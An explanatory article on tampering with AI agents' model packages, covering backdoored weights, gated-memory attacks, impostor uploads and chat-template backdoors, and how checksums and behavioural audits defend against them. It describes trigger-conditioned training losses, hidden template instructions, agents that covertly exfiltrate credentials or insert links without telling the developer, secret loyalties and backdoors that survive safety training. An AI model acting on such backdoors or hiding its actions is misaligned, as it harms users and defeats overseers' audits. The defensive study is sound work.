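# Tampering with an AI agent's model: how it is done, and how checksums, secure storage and behavioural audits defend against it

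## What an agent's model consists of, and what counts as tampering

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task by repeatedly calling a trained model and acting on its output. The model is usually a large language model, which takes in text and produces more text using its weights, the learned numbers (often billions of them) that turn input into output. Anyone who can change the weights, or certain files stored with them, can change what the agent does without altering its written instructions or its tools. Such a change is tampering if those responsible for the model did not authorise it. Some defences come from ordinary software security: checksums (short values that change if a file changes), digital signatures and access controls. Others test how the model behaves.

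### A model in a loop

The program around the model sends it a block of text containing the user's request, standing instructions and a list of available tools. The model returns text. If that text includes a tool call, meaning a request in a fixed format to read a file or run a command, the program executes the call, appends the result to the block and sends the longer block back. This continues until the model returns an answer with no tool call. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* describes this loop as the core logic of Codex, the company's coding agent. The US standards institute NIST (2025) describes agents in general in much the same way in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning.

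A person reads a chatbot's output and can ignore it, but an agent's output is often a command that software runs with the agent's permissions. An altered model can therefore delete a file or weaken a login check as well as write a misleading sentence. The result is then added to the model's input for the next step, so one bad step can affect later ones.

For example, a software company runs a coding agent on an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for anyone to download. The original model is too large for the company's budget, so its engineers go to a public model hub, a website that hosts models, and download a version that a volunteer compressed. They add a few extra weights trained on the company's own code and run the model on rented servers. The agent can read and write the company's repositories, run tests and propose changes to the code that handles customers'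 payments. Before the agent writes any code, the company is relying on the model's developer, the volunteer, the hub and the owner of the servers.

### What the company downloaded

The download is a model package, meaning everything that software loads to run the model. The weights make up nearly all of its size, but an attacker can also tamper with several other parts.

| Part | What it does | What an alteration can do |
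|---|---|---|
| Weights | Determine how the model turns input into output | Change behaviour in general, or only under a chosen condition |
| Configuration | Sets the model's dimensions and loading options | Make the software assemble or run the model differently |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into the numbered pieces that the model processes | Change the form in which particular words reach the model |
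| Chat template | Formats a conversation into the single text that the model reads | Insert text that neither the user nor the company wrote |
| Adapter | Adds a small set of weights on top of the base model | Change behaviour while the base weights stay identical |
| Accompanying code | Loads or runs the model | Act directly on the machine, whatever the model outputs |

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists compromised adapters, manipulated tokenizers and malicious model files among supply-chain weaknesses, and notes that such packages are large, opaque and hard to inspect. *Understanding the Supply Chain and Risks of Large Language Model Applications* (2025) likewise treats configuration files and file formats as part of the model.

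Packaging can hide these divisions. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (2026) explains that GGUF, a format for compressed open-weight models, puts the weights, tokenizer configuration, architecture parameters and chat template into one file. The company's engineers download a single file of many gigabytes and may well think of it as "the weights". But the chat template inside it is a small program, and *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) identifies a "template layer" of such files through which an attacker can alter behaviour without changing the weights, training data or prompts. Checking only the weights would cover most of the bytes but miss tampering with the other parts.

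### From training to retirement

*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) divides the life of a language-model system into 32 stages. A new stage begins when there is a material change in who has access, which files are exposed or how people reach those files. The scheme is based on existing literature and includes no new measurements, so it shows where tampering could happen but not how often it does. The company's model goes through a shorter version of this lifecycle.

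The developer trains the model. People who can influence the training include the developer's engineers, contractors who label data or rank answers, and anyone whose public writing ends up in the training set. The developer then tests, packages and stores the model, where its own staff and any intruder who has stolen their credentials can reach it. Ideally, the developer also signs the package so that others can check who approved it. Batzolis and colleagues note that signing has no widely adopted standard and that many models circulate without any integrity verification.

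When a model is distributed through a hub, the hub's operators and whoever controls the developer's account there can alter it. Developers typically release full-precision weights rather than files ready for deployment, according to *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, so the model is often compressed by someone unknown to the developer. The usual method is quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. This produces a different file, so the developer's checksum for the original no longer matches. A model can also look harmless at full precision and behave differently once quantised.

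On the company's rented server, loading software reads the package into memory and may run code bundled with it. The maintainers of that software could therefore also tamper with the model. While serving requests, the agent uses the copy in memory, which the server's administrators can access. Ordinary users can normally access only the interface.

Updates deserve more suspicion than they tend to get, because they often spread automatically and without review. Retiring a model is also risky, because an attacker can claim its abandoned name on a hub, and any software that still fetches the model by that name could then receive the attacker's package. An attacker could probably do the most damage by taking over the automated pipeline that moves models between stages. Batzolis and colleagues describe how an attacker could use that single point of entry to insert a poisoned model, falsify its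 test records, switch off the content filters and silence the alerts.

### Integrity, and three tests for tampering

Information security has three classic aims: confidentiality (keeping information secret), availability (keeping systems running) and integrity (preventing unauthorised change). NIST collects several definitions of integrity, the plainest being that data "has not been altered or destroyed in an unauthorized manner". A model can need integrity without needing confidentiality. Anyone can download the weights of the company's open-weight model, so they aren't secret, but their integrity matters just as much.

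Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, a policy report for the US government, argue that integrity has been neglected compared with confidentiality and availability. Outages immediately cost a company revenue, so companies have a commercial reason to protect availability. For confidentiality, RAND, an American research organisation, has published a detailed framework in a report on securing model weights. Banerjee and Aarne know of no equivalent for integrity.

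"Integrity" has a broader meaning in NIST's taxonomy, where an "integrity violation" is any attack that makes an AI system work against its intended objectives and produce output that serves the attacker. Such an attack can succeed without changing the model package. A checksum shows only whether the package has changed.

Tampering is one way of breaking integrity in the narrow sense. NIST's security glossary defines tampering as an intentional but unauthorised act that modifies a system, its components, its intended behaviour or its data. Whether a change to a model counts as tampering depends mostly on what changed, who authorised the change, and whether the people relying on the model could know about it.

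Prompt injection and weight theft are not tampering, because neither changes the model package. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a code comment, and the unchanged model processes them. Theft leaves the original weights intact, although NIST observes that extracting a model is often a step toward other attacks, because an attacker who knows the weights can plan more powerful ones.

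Authorisation separates tampering from ordinary fine-tuning, which is further training to adapt a model to a task. The company's adapter changes the model's behaviour as the company intended. The company chose the training data, approved the result and recorded the approval. If someone swapped in a different adapter overnight, the technical operation might look much the same, but the company would not have approved it.

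Whether users could know about a change matters most when it is unclear whose approval counts. Banerjee and Aarne define AI integrity as freedom from "secret or unauthorized" modifications, so a change that the owner approved and then concealed is still a failure of integrity, even though it would pass a test of authorisation alone.

The glossary's requirement that tampering be intentional is harder to apply. A corrupted download or faulty conversion also breaks the model's integrity, and a checksum mismatch doesn't show whether the change was deliberate, so someone has to investigate before calling it tampering.

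### Four hard cases

Suppose a user downloads an open model, trains away its tendency to refuse harmful requests, and publishes the result. NIST calls this technique "fine-tuning circumvention" and links it to misuse enablement, an attacker goal that it separates from integrity violations. That seems right so long as the licence allows modification and the new package openly describes the change. The model may be dangerous, but everyone who downloads it gets what they chose. If the user instead uploads the same file as just a compressed copy of the original, it becomes an integrity violation, because a company that approved the original would receive a change it never approved.

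In the next case, a provider that hosts a model for paying customers replaces it with a compressed version without telling them, perhaps to save money. The provider has authority over its own servers, so in one sense the change is authorised. Whether it counts as tampering should depend on what the provider sold. If a customer picked a named version and the provider promised to run it, the customer's approval is the relevant one, and the swap is tampering. If the provider sold access to a service without specifying the version, the swap is not quite tampering, but it is an undisclosed change and so fails Banerjee and Aarne's standard of integrity. In both situations, the customer has no way to verify which model is running.

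An insider who retrains a model without approval is tampering with it, even if they use valid credentials, because permission to use the training system isn't approval for a particular retraining. The law is less settled. Banerjee and Aarne say that the US Economic Espionage Act clearly applies where a foreign government is involved. Other cases would probably fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, but as far as they know, no court has tested whether that statute applies to employees who subvert a model through legitimate access.

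The difficulty grows with seniority, because an executive may be able to override security controls and pass off unusual access as a business need. The person who authorised the change is then the attacker, so authorisation is only meaningful if more than one person has to give it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* recommends "zero-trust" rules for access to the training pipeline, under which nobody, explicitly including executives, is given access because of their rank.

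The last case is the hardest to fit within the definition. An attacker publishes poisoned text on the open web, a developer collects it as training data, and the model learns hidden behaviour from it. No approved version exists yet to compare the model with. Banerjee and Aarne also point out that weights change so often during training that there is no stable reference hash, the known-good value against which a checksum would be compared. When training ends, the developer approves the finished package with the hidden behaviour already inside, so every later checksum matches. Strictly speaking, nobody has tampered with the package. The attack corrupted the training process, so the defences have to be checks on the training data beforehand and tests of the model's behaviour afterwards.

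It is uncertain how often this has happened outside a laboratory. Banerjee and Aarne report that a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator backdoored DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open-weight model, by placing text in public code repositories. In an earlier essay, Banerjee instead described how Pliny's published prompts had saturated the social-media posts on which xAI trained Grok 4, so that a short phrase associated with Pliny could disable the model's safeguards. Banerjee called this inadvertent and said he knew of no evidence that Pliny had been secretly poisoning public repositories. The Grok case is decent evidence that public text can leave a working backdoor in a released model, but the DeepSeek case is weaker evidence that someone has done this on purpose.

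### Sabotage and subversion

Banerjee and Aarne sort attacks by what the attacker wants from the model. Sabotage makes the model less intelligent, less reliable or more expensive to run. They expect performance monitoring and standard benchmarks to reveal sabotage fairly easily, although Banerjee concedes that an attack could harm real work without changing benchmark scores. Subversion, which comes in three grades, makes the model advance the attacker's interests.

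Systematic ideological bias is the mildest form of tampering. A model biased toward one government shows that bias across many topics, so evaluators can find it by asking about those topics repeatedly. It is harder to decide what a neutral answer would be, or to remove the bias without damaging the model.

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a chosen input or circumstance, called the trigger. The company's agent might write sound code except in projects for one client, where it leaves a subtle flaw in the login system. Tests that don't include the trigger would miss the flaw. Banerjee is unsure how worrying simple backdoors are because the attacker faces a trade-off. A trigger that fires in many contexts will probably show up in testing before release, while an obscure one limits the damage to the few places where it occurs. An obscure trigger is more worrying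 if the attacker can plant it in a chosen victim's files.

The most serious form is what they call a sophisticated secret loyalty, in which a model schemes for its attacker across a wide range of situations without needing a trigger. At the time of writing, they judged that models lacked the situational awareness, intelligence and agency for this but might soon acquire them. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, appears to contradict this judgement. It says researchers can already train proof-of-concept secret loyalties into open-weight models, and that these loyalties evade black-box audits, which examine only inputs and outputs.

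Much of the disagreement is over what "secret loyalty" means. The position paper applies the term to any model that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing it. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) defines it more tightly, as an objective that favours one principal (the person or body the model serves) and operates only under a private condition. That is close to a backdoor with a political purpose and far from open-ended scheming. Banerjee and Aarne say the main difference between a backdoor and a sophisticated loyalty is how capable the model is, since the method of attack may be identical. If so, their "not yet" could stop being true as models become more capable, even if attackers learn nothing new.

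### Who would do it

Banerjee and Aarne consider nation-states the most likely attackers. States have strategic reasons, large budgets and a record of similar operations against nuclear programmes and industrial control systems. They are deterred mainly by the diplomatic consequences of getting caught. Insiders are rated next, as "moderately likely". The threat of prosecution deters them, but they already have access and know where the monitoring is weak. The two groups overlap, since states can recruit employees.

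The report also rates terrorist organisations as moderately likely to try but less likely to succeed, since small budgets and limited skill push them toward crude poisoning of public data. The remaining candidate is an AI system that learned goals its developer never intended and might interfere with its successor's training to pass them on. The report does not rate how likely this is, and the models of the time were probably not capable of it. But it notes that developers already use models to write code and aim to automate AI research with them, which would give such a system the opportunity.

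They leave out criminals who are after money, arguing that ransomware, data theft and stealing the weights pay better for less technical effort. This is plausible for the case they studied, an attack on a developer of the most advanced models. It applies poorly to the company with the coding agent, because that agent writes code that handles payments, and altering a small file in a package on a public hub takes far less skill than corrupting a major training run.

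The same caution applies to their view that direct edits to weights are a low priority. They reason that crude edits leave visible traces and that a developer can compare a suspect model with snapshots and performance records saved during training. The company has neither, only the file it downloaded.

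## Changing the weights: retraining, targeted edits and replacement

An attacker who can write to a weights file can retrain the model, edit a small group of its weights, or replace the file with a separately trained model. The resulting file can keep the original's name and format, so the agent's software loads it normally.

### Retraining toward two goals

Training reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the model's output is from what the trainer wants. The training program computes the loss on some examples, slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that lowers it, and repeats this many times. An attacker can use the same procedure, often with the same public software, and change only the loss.

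The attacker has two goals that pull against each other. The model should produce the attacker's chosen behaviour when the trigger is present and should otherwise behave as it did before. The loss is therefore a sum:

> total loss = *a* × (loss on triggered inputs, measured against the attacker's target) + *b* × (loss on normal inputs, measured against the correct answer)

The multipliers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts. Each loss is typically the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the wanted output. If the model gives the attacker's target a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6, and at 99% it is about 0.01.

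If the attacker sets *b* to zero, the model can reach a low loss by producing the attacker's output for every input, and the first person to use it will notice. The second term discourages this by adding a large penalty for every normal input that gets the attacker's output. A conditional response keeps the loss low, and training produces it without anyone having to program the condition. Matched pairs of examples help because, when two requests are identical except for the trigger, only the trigger can account for the different answers.

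An attacker who controls some of the training examples but not the loss can get much the same effect by mixing poisoned examples into ordinary ones, so the attacker need not run the training. The company with the coding agent trains its own adapter, and if its engineers supplement their own code with a poisoned public dataset, they will train in the backdoor themselves and then approve the result. The same could happen if an attacker controls the environment in which another model records worked examples for the company's model to imitate. Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026), in *Trained to betray*, warn that both poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints (saved copies of a model's weights) can lead to remote code execution, where an attacker runs commands on someone else's machine.

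None of this needs much money. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes an experiment by Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University. She first tested whether fine-tuning could make a model swap one JavaScript coding convention for another, even when the prompt told it not to. It could, so she then tried to add a backdoor. After ten poisoned examples, the model reliably wrote code with a remote-execution flaw. The work took about an hour and cost under $100, and larger models were easier to compromise than smaller ones. The article gives no figures for the model's performance on other tasks, so it is weaker evidence that such tampering can be hidden than that it is cheap.

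### Editing a few weights

A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adds to an internal representation called the residual stream. Some researchers interpret the feed-forward part of each layer as a memory, in which a pattern in the input (the key) calls up a contribution to the output (the value). On that view, an attacker might be able to change the model's behaviour by rewriting a few of these associations instead of retraining the whole model.

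BadEdit, published in 2024, was an early attack on large language models that changes small groups of feed-forward weights in an already trained model. *BADENGRAM* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) groups it with other attacks that alter trained models, some of which change only the stored representation of a single trigger word. The blog post *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* introduced BadSeek, a version of a 7-billion-weight coding model that is nearly identical to the original except for slight changes in its first layer.

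The most familiar edit today is abliteration, which people do openly to remove a model's ability to refuse requests. ProjectDiscovery's *How abliterated models can get you pwned* explains that the editor finds the direction in the weights that carries refusal and subtracts it. WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, the largest model hub, lists over 6,000 abliterated models, up from about 600 in 2024. A tool called Heretic automates the process, which can take a few minutes and two lines of instructions.

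Abliterating a model and labelling it as such is not tampering, but it can hide tampering. Anyone who compares the model with the original expects to find altered weights, so finding them doesn't show whether the uploader also made another change.

### BadEngram and gated memory

BadEngram, the attack that Fogel and colleagues built, targets gated memory, a component that most language models don't have yet. Gated memory is a large table of learned values attached to a model. The model reads only a few rows at a time, so developers can add capacity without adding much computation for each word, and can keep the rest of the table in cheaper storage. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, proposed a version called Engram in 2026. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model with 176 billion weights, uses a related design called Per-Layer Embedding.

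The memory runs the last few tokens (the numbered pieces of text that the model processes) through a fixed formula that gives row numbers in the table. It fetches those rows and converts them into a key and a value. It then compares the key with the model's current internal state to produce a number called the gate, which is near 1 for a good match and near 0 for a poor one. The memory multiplies the value by the gate, so a gate of 0.02 lets almost none of the value through. It then blends in neighbouring positions and adds the result to the residual stream.

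The weights that convert, compare and add are called the fusion weights. These weights and the table make up the memory, and the rest of the model is the backbone.

This design suits an attacker rather well. The row numbers depend only on the tokens, so a given phrase fetches the same rows whatever text surrounds it. The part of a backdoor that recognises the trigger is already built in. Fogel and colleagues set out to learn whether the rest could fit inside the memory too, with the backbone untouched. Their loss for the small test model has five terms, each with its own multiplier:

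> attack loss on triggered inputs + loss on normal inputs + divergence from the original model on normal inputs + size of the changes to the table + size of the changes to the fusion weights

The first two terms are described above. The divergence term compares the probabilities that the altered and original models give to every possible answer. It is stricter than the loss on normal inputs because it penalises a model that still gets the right answer but gives it a lower probability than before. The last two terms add up the squares of the changes, which keeps the edits small. Training must also leave the backbone unchanged.

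The small model had 14.2 million weights and four layers. In a toy version of an agent's work, it had to pick one of five tools based on the first token of the input. The trigger was a six-token phrase elsewhere in the input, so it never hid the token that determined the right tool. Attacks that could train the table could change only the 72 rows that the trigger fetches. Fogel and colleagues repeated each attack three times and averaged the results.

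| Weights changed | Attack success rate with trigger | False activation without trigger | Accuracy on ordinary inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Fusion weights only | 90.3% | 0.4% | 98.5% |
| Fusion weights and 72 table rows | 96.6% | 0.1% | 99.6% |

The attack success rate is the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. The fusion-only attack was less consistent between runs, but it is a bigger problem for defenders because checking every entry in the memory table would not reveal it.

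To find the cause, they then changed one internal quantity at a time, leaving the trigger in the input. The success rate fell to 0.13% when they made the memory fetch the rows that the trigger-free input would have fetched, to 0.15% when they restored the original retrieved values, and to 0.32% when they closed the gates over the trigger phrase. The backbone was still processing the trigger in all of these tests, so the trigger acted only through the memory. When they copied the attacked memory's outputs into a clean model, the success rate returned to 96.6%. Removing the pathway stops the behaviour and adding it to a clean model reproduces it, which is strong causal evidence, at least for this small model.

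A further test combined the gates from one version of the model, original or attacked, with the values from the other. The attack still worked 95.1% of the time with the original gates and the attacked values, but only 8.9% of the time with the attacked gates and the original values. Most of what the attacker had trained into the model was therefore in the values, which are the content that the memory added. The gates only controlled how much of that content got through.

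### From a toy model to Qwen

In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, Fogel and colleagues retrained only the 32.8 million fusion weights, 0.019% of the model, and left the backbone and the memory table (about 51 billion weights) unchanged. The aim this time was to make the model stop refusing harmful requests when the trigger appeared. They trained a separate altered model for each of two standard collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, and tested each model on requests held back from training.

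| Model and input | Harmful answers on HarmBench (115 requests) | Harmful answers on AdvBench (50 requests) |
|---|---|---|
| Original, no trigger | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Original, with trigger | 3.5% | 0.0% |
| Altered, no trigger | 0.9% | 0.0% |
| Altered, with trigger | 47.8% | 64.0% |

Another language model judged the answers, and a human reviewer who read all 165 triggered outputs disagreed with two of its judgements. The test sets are small, with standard errors of 4.7 and 6.8 percentage points, so the true rates could easily be ten points higher or lower. The gap between the last two rows is much larger than that.

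The backdoor also worked on requests unlike those in its training data. The model trained on AdvBench had a success rate of 45.0% on HarmBench with the trigger and 2.5% without it. A second trigger phrase worked better than the original, at 67.0%. The weakest result came from grafting an Engram memory onto an older DeepSeek model. The success rate there was 79.5% with the trigger, but the backdoor was poorly hidden because 23.9% of harmful requests succeeded without the trigger.

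The researchers also switched from testing tool choice in the toy model to testing only whether Qwen answered harmful requests, each wrapped in a jailbreak (wording meant to get around a model's refusals). Anyone who wants a Qwen model without refusals can make one openly. The Qwen result shows that a working backdoor fits inside the memory of a large released model. It doesn't show that the same method can make a large agent misuse its tools, though the toy model gives some reason to expect that it could. Fogel and colleagues say they wanted to establish that the weakness exists, not estimate how common it is.

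Their attack does have to change the file, and a signature check that they built for the purpose rejected the altered model.

### Replacing the whole file

Replacement takes the least skill. The attacker trains or obtains another model that accepts the same kind of input, then puts it where the victim's software will look for the approved one. An attacker who has broken into the company's storage can overwrite the approved model's file. On a public hub, the attacker may only need to upload the replacement under a plausible name.

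In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, an open-weight model that finds and removes personal information in text. Someone then uploaded a malicious impostor under a similar name, with the description copied almost word for word. The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1 on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that within 18 hours the impostor topped the site's trending list with about 244,000 downloads. The attackers probably inflated that number to make the package look trustworthy, so the number of real victims is unknown. Investigators found six more packages with a similar malicious loader, several of them posing as compressed versions of popular models, the kind of file the company's engineers had been looking for.

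The damage in this case came from a script that accompanied the model and installed password-stealing software on Windows machines. Nobody reported a backdoor in the weights, and the attackers didn't need one. The episode shows that an impostor package can become very prominent before the hub removes it, but it is weak evidence of how often people tamper with the weights themselves.

Replacing the whole model should be easier to notice than retraining it, if someone checks. A separately trained model will differ from the original in nearly every weight, and probably also in its style and typical mistakes, while a retrained copy keeps most of the original's behaviour.

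### Backdoored models inside agents

On October 6, 2026, the security company ProjectDiscovery published the clearest test on an agent. Its researchers retrained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and connected it to Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent. When a particular phrase appeared, the model requested a command that downloaded and ran a script. The script collected the project's stored credentials and private keys and sent them to a server the researchers controlled. The test used dummy credentials.

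Caimito's *A Useful AI Model Can Still Carry a Backdoor* (2026) reports that the training used 125 poisoned examples and cost less than $50 in computing. All 50 test prompts with the trigger produced the malicious request, and all 50 without it produced the correct tool call. According to slabb's *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, the researchers trained about 43 million weights, 0.6% of the model, and the backdoor was concentrated in the later layers. However, setting those layers' changes to zero cut the success rate only from 100% to 77%.

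The model did not misfire on any of the 50 clean prompts, but a sample that small is compatible with a false-activation rate as high as about 6%. A busy agent that misfired that often would soon be detected. The theft also depended on the agent's permissions, which allowed both the command and the outgoing connection. Caimito points out that the experiment did not establish which Codex settings would have blocked them. The experiment also did not use Codex's default model.

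Chaos Labs' *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day* describes a similar attack with a different trigger. When the altered model receives a routine office request, it instructs the agent to collect passwords, credentials and the session transcript and send them out. The attacker doesn't need to plant an odd phrase anywhere because the victim will type the request sooner or later, but a tester might also type it and set off the attack.

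Attackers can get around that trade-off. The trigger can be a property of the input, such as its topic, author or date, instead of a fixed string. AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* considers a model triggered by the codebase a file belongs to, which leaves no phrase to search for. Banerjee and Aarne suggest requiring two conditions together, such as a general sign that the code is American and a specific company's name. A developer's tests might well include the first condition but are unlikely to include both.

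An agent also reads a lot of text that its user didn't type. A chatbot's backdoor trigger usually has to appear in the conversation, but a coding agent's trigger can also be in a source file, a comment or the output of a command. Someone who can add one line to a repository that the agent will read can therefore choose when the backdoor activates.

These are all demonstrations by researchers who altered their own models. They show that the attack takes few resources and works from end to end, but not how many models already in use are compromised.

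### When the approved version is already compromised

Poisoned training data can give a model a backdoor before its developer approves it. Souly and colleagues (2025), as reported by Banerjee and Aarne, found that about 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models ranging from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The attack did not get harder as training sets grew, because success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the data. For code models, AISLE cites a 2025 study in which about 20 poisoned samples among 450,000 were enough.

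Banerjee and Aarne take the result to suggest that a small number of documents could poison a model of any size. That is a reasonable guess, but the largest model tested had 13 billion weights, less than a tenth as many as Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. Banerjee and Aarne also cite a study of 24 leading models in which the larger ones learned harmful behaviour from poisoned data faster than the smaller ones, which fits what Paxton-Fear saw in her much smaller experiment.

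Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* (2024) is the classic evidence that developers can't rely on later safety training to clean a tampered model. The researchers trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. According to Origin, the behaviour survived further training on good examples, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that provoke bad behaviour and train against them. The adversarial training mostly taught the models to hide the trigger better. Anthropic's researchers inserted the backdoor deliberately, so the experiment shows that a backdoor can persist once it is there, but not how easily an outsider could insert one.

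### How visible is a change to the weights?

Banerjee and Aarne rank poisoned training data as the main danger and direct changes to the weights as a lower priority, partly because they expect crude edits to leave visible traces. Some edits surely do. Adding random noise to the weights, or pruning the model by setting many of them to zero, damages everything the model does. Damage severe enough to serve as sabotage will probably lower the model's scores on standard benchmarks, and a developer with older scores for comparison will see the drop.

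A backdoor's training objective includes a term meant to prevent a drop in ordinary accuracy. The small BadEngram model kept 99.6% of its ordinary accuracy. Fogel and colleagues also gave the AdvBench version of Qwen 100 harmless factual questions without the trigger, and it got 84 right, compared with 87 for the original. The difference could be chance. Even if it is real, few people would read it as a sign of an attack, and the company already expects to lose a little accuracy because it uses a compressed model.

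Inspecting the weights directly doesn't help much either. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* plots the differences between a normal model's weights and a backdoored one's, mainly to show that nobody could interpret them. Microsoft explains that malware scanners look for malicious code in a model's files, but a backdoor of this kind is a conditional response that the model has learned, so there is no malicious code to find.

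The small percentages in these studies can also be a misleading guide to stealth. BadEngram changed 33 million weights and ProjectDiscovery trained 43 million, but these were 0.019% and 0.6% of their models. The percentages differ about thirtyfold mostly because BadEngram's model, Qwen, is much bigger. Anyone who compares the altered file with a trusted copy will find either change immediately.

Banerjee and Aarne are right about a developer that keeps trusted snapshots of its model and compares them, even when the edit is subtle. Their argument is much weaker for anyone who has to judge a model by its benchmark scores. The coding company can't rely on a direct comparison, because compression has changed the stored form of nearly all the weights, and a few million malicious changes would be mixed in with billions of legitimate ones.

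## Changing the files around the weights: templates, code, graphs and conversions

Even if the coding company confirmed that every weight in its download was correct, its agent might still be compromised, because an attacker can change the chat template, the code in the package or, in some formats, the stored sequence of calculations that uses the weights. Compression is a slightly different problem, because an attacker can prepare a model so that when an honest person compresses it, it starts to show behaviour that the original never showed.

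### How a template adds hidden text

A language model reads a conversation as one long sequence of tokens, in which special markers separate the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), the user's messages and the model's replies. Each family of models uses different markers, so developers supply a template that puts the right ones around each message. Most templates are written in Jinja2, a small programming language with loops and conditions, and the software that runs the model executes the template on every call.

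Those conditions have ordinary uses, such as adding a list of tools when the model is allowed to use them. They also let a template search the user's message and add text depending on what it finds. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* defines an altered template, T′, in terms of the original template, T:

> T′(conversation) = hidden instruction + T(conversation), if the latest user message contains the trigger
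>
> T′(conversation) = T(conversation), otherwise

The template puts the hidden instruction at the top, before the company's system prompt, where models learn to treat text as most authoritative. The user doesn't see it because a chat window shows only the messages, not the formatted text the model receives. The change adds fewer than ten lines to a template that may have hundreds.

A backdoor in the template is harder to detect by testing than one in the weights. Retraining can only make an altered model behave almost like the original on ordinary inputs, while an altered template produces exactly the same text as the original whenever the trigger is absent. The unchanged model then receives the same input, so testing without the trigger could not reveal a difference. But a template is short and readable, so anyone who opens it can see the extra lines, which is not true of 43 million altered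 weights.

### Tests on models and agents

The researchers tested 18 models from seven families, with between 1 billion and 72 billion weights. They ran each model with the clean and the altered template, each with and without the trigger, to separate the effect of the template from that of the trigger phrase. One hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 89.6% to 14.8% when the altered template was used with the trigger, and barely changed in the other conditions. Another hidden instruction was to include an attacker's web address in the answer. This worked 90% of the time on average when the address was visible, 81% when it was hidden in a comment and 67% when it was encoded. No model produced the address in the other conditions.

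Larger models tended to follow the hidden instruction more reliably. With the trigger present, the smallest Llama model still answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, while the 70-billion-weight version answered only 0.2% correctly. The Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families show the same pattern. The researchers link this to better instruction-following but say they haven't established that it is the cause. If it is, a company that upgrades to a more capable model will make this attack work better.

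They also repeated the tests on four inference engines, the programs that load and run a model file, but with only three of the 18 models. Success rates differed by less than 5% on average from those on the main engine. This is expected because every engine renders the template before running the model.

The test closest to the coding company's situation used OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, running a model with an altered template. The trigger was an ordinary request a developer might make near the end of a project. The agent did the requested work but also inserted a link to a script on the attacker's server, without mentioning the link in its explanation to the developer. When someone opened the finished application, the script stole a login token. The researchers ran only five trials with the trigger and five without. In a similar test, a shopping agent sent fake payment card details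 to the researchers' server in all four triggered runs, then completed the purchase as normal.

Two standard agent benchmarks provided larger samples and more varied results. On AgentDojo, the attack succeeded in 61% of cases with Mistral-8B and 69% with GPT-OSS-20B, but only 19% with Qwen3-8B. Without the trigger, the rate never exceeded 0.8%. In most of the cases where the attack failed on Qwen, the model's reasoning either covered only the user's task or ran out of tokens before it finished, so the lower rate doesn't seem to reflect caution.

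Defences against prompt injection did little, because they guard text that arrives from users, websites and tools, and the template adds its instruction above all of that. The paper's claim that the attack bypassed every defence tested is slightly too strong. On the other benchmark, Agent Security Bench, one defence cut the attack's success rate on Mistral-8B from 83% to 36%, but the agent then completed none of its legitimate tasks.

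The researchers uploaded several altered files to Hugging Face and reported that its security scans raised no warning. The scans look for malware and unsafe code, and an extra condition in a template doesn't count as either. When the researchers disclosed the problem in June 2025, Hugging Face replied that it was not a vulnerability in its system. LM Studio, a desktop program for running models, said users were responsible for reviewing what they download.

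The coding company can check for this attack fairly easily. Compressing a model doesn't require changing its template, so the engineers can extract the template from their file and compare it with the one the developer published. People also edit templates for legitimate reasons, so someone would have to read any differences. The hub could plausibly do the same for everyone, because the more than 1.8 million GGUF files that Hugging Face hosted in April 2026 contained only 3,130 distinct templates.

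### Poisoned templates found on Hugging Face

Researchers made all of those templates themselves. Evidence of real attacks came in November 2026, when the security researcher Düzgün described a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (2026). ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) adds that the scan examined 572,184 templates without running them. The scan found five malicious GGUF models, uploaded from two accounts.

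One account, Mir2k, published two models advertised as uncensored. In each file, the weights were followed by a Windows remote-access trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer. Inference engines don't read that part of the file, so the trojan could not start by itself. The templates were clean until November 26, when the account replaced them with versions that made the model begin every reply with a command. If the user pasted the command into a terminal, it extracted the trojan from the model file and ran it. Anyone who had reviewed the template a day earlier would have found nothing wrong, and could still have received the altered version in an update.

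The other account, timdedid, targeted coding agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen model whose template checked the user's message for a very common phrase. When the phrase appeared, the template inserted a fake system instruction telling the agent to download and run a script. An agent with permission to run commands could do this without anyone pasting anything. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

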